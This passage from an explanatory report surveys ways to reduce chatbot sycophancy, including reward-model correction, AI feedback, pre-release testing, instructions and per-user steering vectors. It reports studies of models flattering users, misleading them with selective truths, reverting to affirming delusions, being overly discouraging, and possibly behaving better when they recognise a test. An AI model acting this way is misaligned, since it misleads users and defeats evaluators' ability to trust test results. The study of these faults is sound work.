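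Correcting a reward model's preferences too strongly can do harm. When the researchers tried to remove a general preference for stated confidence, one model's scores tracked correctness about twice as well as before. For another, whose preference for confident answers had been partly justified, the correlation between the confidence it favoured and correctness fell from 0.35 to 0.13, although a gentler correction left the correlation unchanged. Several recent reward models also scored long correct answers too low, apparently because their developers had tried to stop them from favouring length.

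The method couldn't cleanly remove some biases, including sycophancy. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on questions that each model got right when the user expressed no view. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the pattern associated with agreement reduced this, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right or caused other losses. The repair in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* similarly made reward models penalise flattery too much.

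These results may be compatible with those of Papadatos and Freedman, who tested comments on poems and did not check whether the penalty also reduced justified agreement. Both studies suggest that a company can make a reward model favour agreement less, but it is harder to remove only unjustified agreement.

### Rewarding something other than approval

For questions with checkable answers, a company can reward correctness directly. Wen and colleagues found that this made models more accurate and their mistakes less misleading. But many requests for advice have no answer to check against, and a chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false. Someone who asks whether a supplement works might be told about two trials that found a benefit but not about eight that found none. This answer would still be rewarded if each statement were checked separately.

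*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who update their beliefs rationally but may not know that the chatbot flatters them. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. More sycophancy led more users to become firmly convinced of something false, even compared with a chatbot that made things up without trying to agree. The Decoder reports that restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Users who knew about the flattery were also at lower risk, but not immune. The simulation shows that selective truth can mislead users in principle, but it doesn't measure how often this happens to real people.

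Written principles can cover questions that have no answer key. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges answers against a list of principles, and its judgments train the reward model. A company could include a principle that an answer should correct a false belief even if the user will dislike the correction. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback from rules or models because, in their theory, sycophancy comes from human preferences.

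However, using a language model as the rater can bring the same bias back. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' work, language models acting as judges chose flattering answers more often than people did. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' training experiments were also language models, and they rewarded false claims when they couldn't see the outcome. Replacing a human rater with a language model therefore helps little if the model has the same information and judges the answer by how satisfying it seems.

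AI feedback may also favour the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model compared with several others, and whether this predicted the answer's reward. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. The researchers suggest that reward models learn these styles from preference data that includes text written by those language models. If so, training could pass an older model's style on to its successors even if no user had asked for it. Companies can limit this by including varied reference data in every round.

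### Testing for sycophancy before release

A company can refuse to release a chatbot that training has made too agreeable. After April 2025, OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block a launch. For this to work, the company has to decide beforehand how much sycophancy is too much and be willing to reject a model that users like.

An overall limit on sycophancy can miss problems with particular subjects. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A model with these rates would pass a test that allowed 10% overall.

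Companies that test a chatbot for sycophancy also need to test for the opposite fault, or they might reward it for contradicting people who are right. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

The same card reports that Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it might be in a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it will score as less sycophantic than it is in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Companies can reduce this problem by also checking samples of real conversations, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

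A less agreeable chatbot may be less popular. A Korean-language article by Lee (2026), *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment in which Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. People whose chatbot validated their views enjoyed the conversation more, and were keener to use the chatbot again, than people whose chatbot challenged them. Those who were challenged felt they had learned more, and wrote longer and more developed messages. The third chatbot, an ordinary one with no special instructions, had much the same effects as the validating one. If a company ran an A/B test on these chatbots and measured enjoyment or return visits, the challenging one would probably lose.

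When a model does badly in a sycophancy test, changing its instructions is quicker than retraining it. Lee reports that in a Georgia Institute of Technology simulation publicised in October 2026, an instruction not to simply agree led to 73.8% fewer answers that went along with a delusion. The instruction doesn't change the reward, so the company would have to use it again with every new model that had learned the same tendency.

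Instructions may also lose their effect during a conversation. In small, informal tests reported in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) told models to be honest after they had begun to affirm a simulated user's delusion. The models pushed back at first but returned to affirming it within a few turns. The same models could criticise the claims when shown them outside the conversation. Luthra suspects that a model's own earlier replies make it more likely to agree again. An instruction given at the start might last longer, since there would be no such replies yet, but these tests don't establish whether it would.

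### Adapting to one person at a time

Companies could also adapt answers to each user while leaving the shared model unchanged, so that one user's taste doesn't affect everyone. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, describe a way to do this without giving the model a written profile of the user. When someone asks for a change, such as a shorter answer or a missing step, the method records the model's activations for the original answer and for the revised one. It subtracts the first from the second and averages the differences across that person's conversations to get a list of numbers called a steering vector. When the same person asks a new question, the system adds a multiple of this vector to the model's activations, which makes the answer more like the revisions the person usually requests.

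The researchers tested the method on 40 simulated users based on public LinkedIn profiles. Each user had 60 conversations with each of two Qwen3 models. Another language model then judged answers on new topics from that user's point of view. With the best settings, steering raised the smaller model's score from 1,364 to 1,605 on the Elo scale used in chess. A 241-point lead means the steered answer should win about 80% of direct comparisons.

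Much of this gain may have had little to do with individual tastes. For five of the users, the researchers also tried other people's steering vectors. On the smaller model, a user's own vector scored only 32 to 72 points higher than theirs, which corresponds to winning about 55–60% of comparisons. The other people's vectors may therefore have captured changes that most of the simulated users liked, such as a clearer layout.

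The main objection to this approach is that it reproduces the original problem for each user. Someone who regularly asks for more reassurance would get a vector that makes later answers more reassuring, including answers about plans that deserve criticism. Wang and colleagues warn that users may favour sycophancy, unwarranted confidence or unsafe content, and that a system shouldn't satisfy such preferences unconditionally. They did not test whether steering made answers less accurate.

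A problem in one person's vector is easier to contain in some ways, because the vector doesn't change anyone else's answers and the company can delete it without retraining the model. The vector also works only with the model version it came from, so updating the model interrupts the habit. But the habit can return if the company calculates a new vector from the same conversations.

Sycophancy may also be harder to notice in a personalised system, because a test on the shared model would not detect the effect of adding a particular user's vector. The company would also have to test the model with a sample of those vectors. It could try to personalise only length, layout and level of detail, and apply the same standards of accuracy and frankness to everyone. UPSHIFT can't easily make that separation because it combines everything a user has asked for into one vector, so a person who wants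 shorter answers and more praise would get both.
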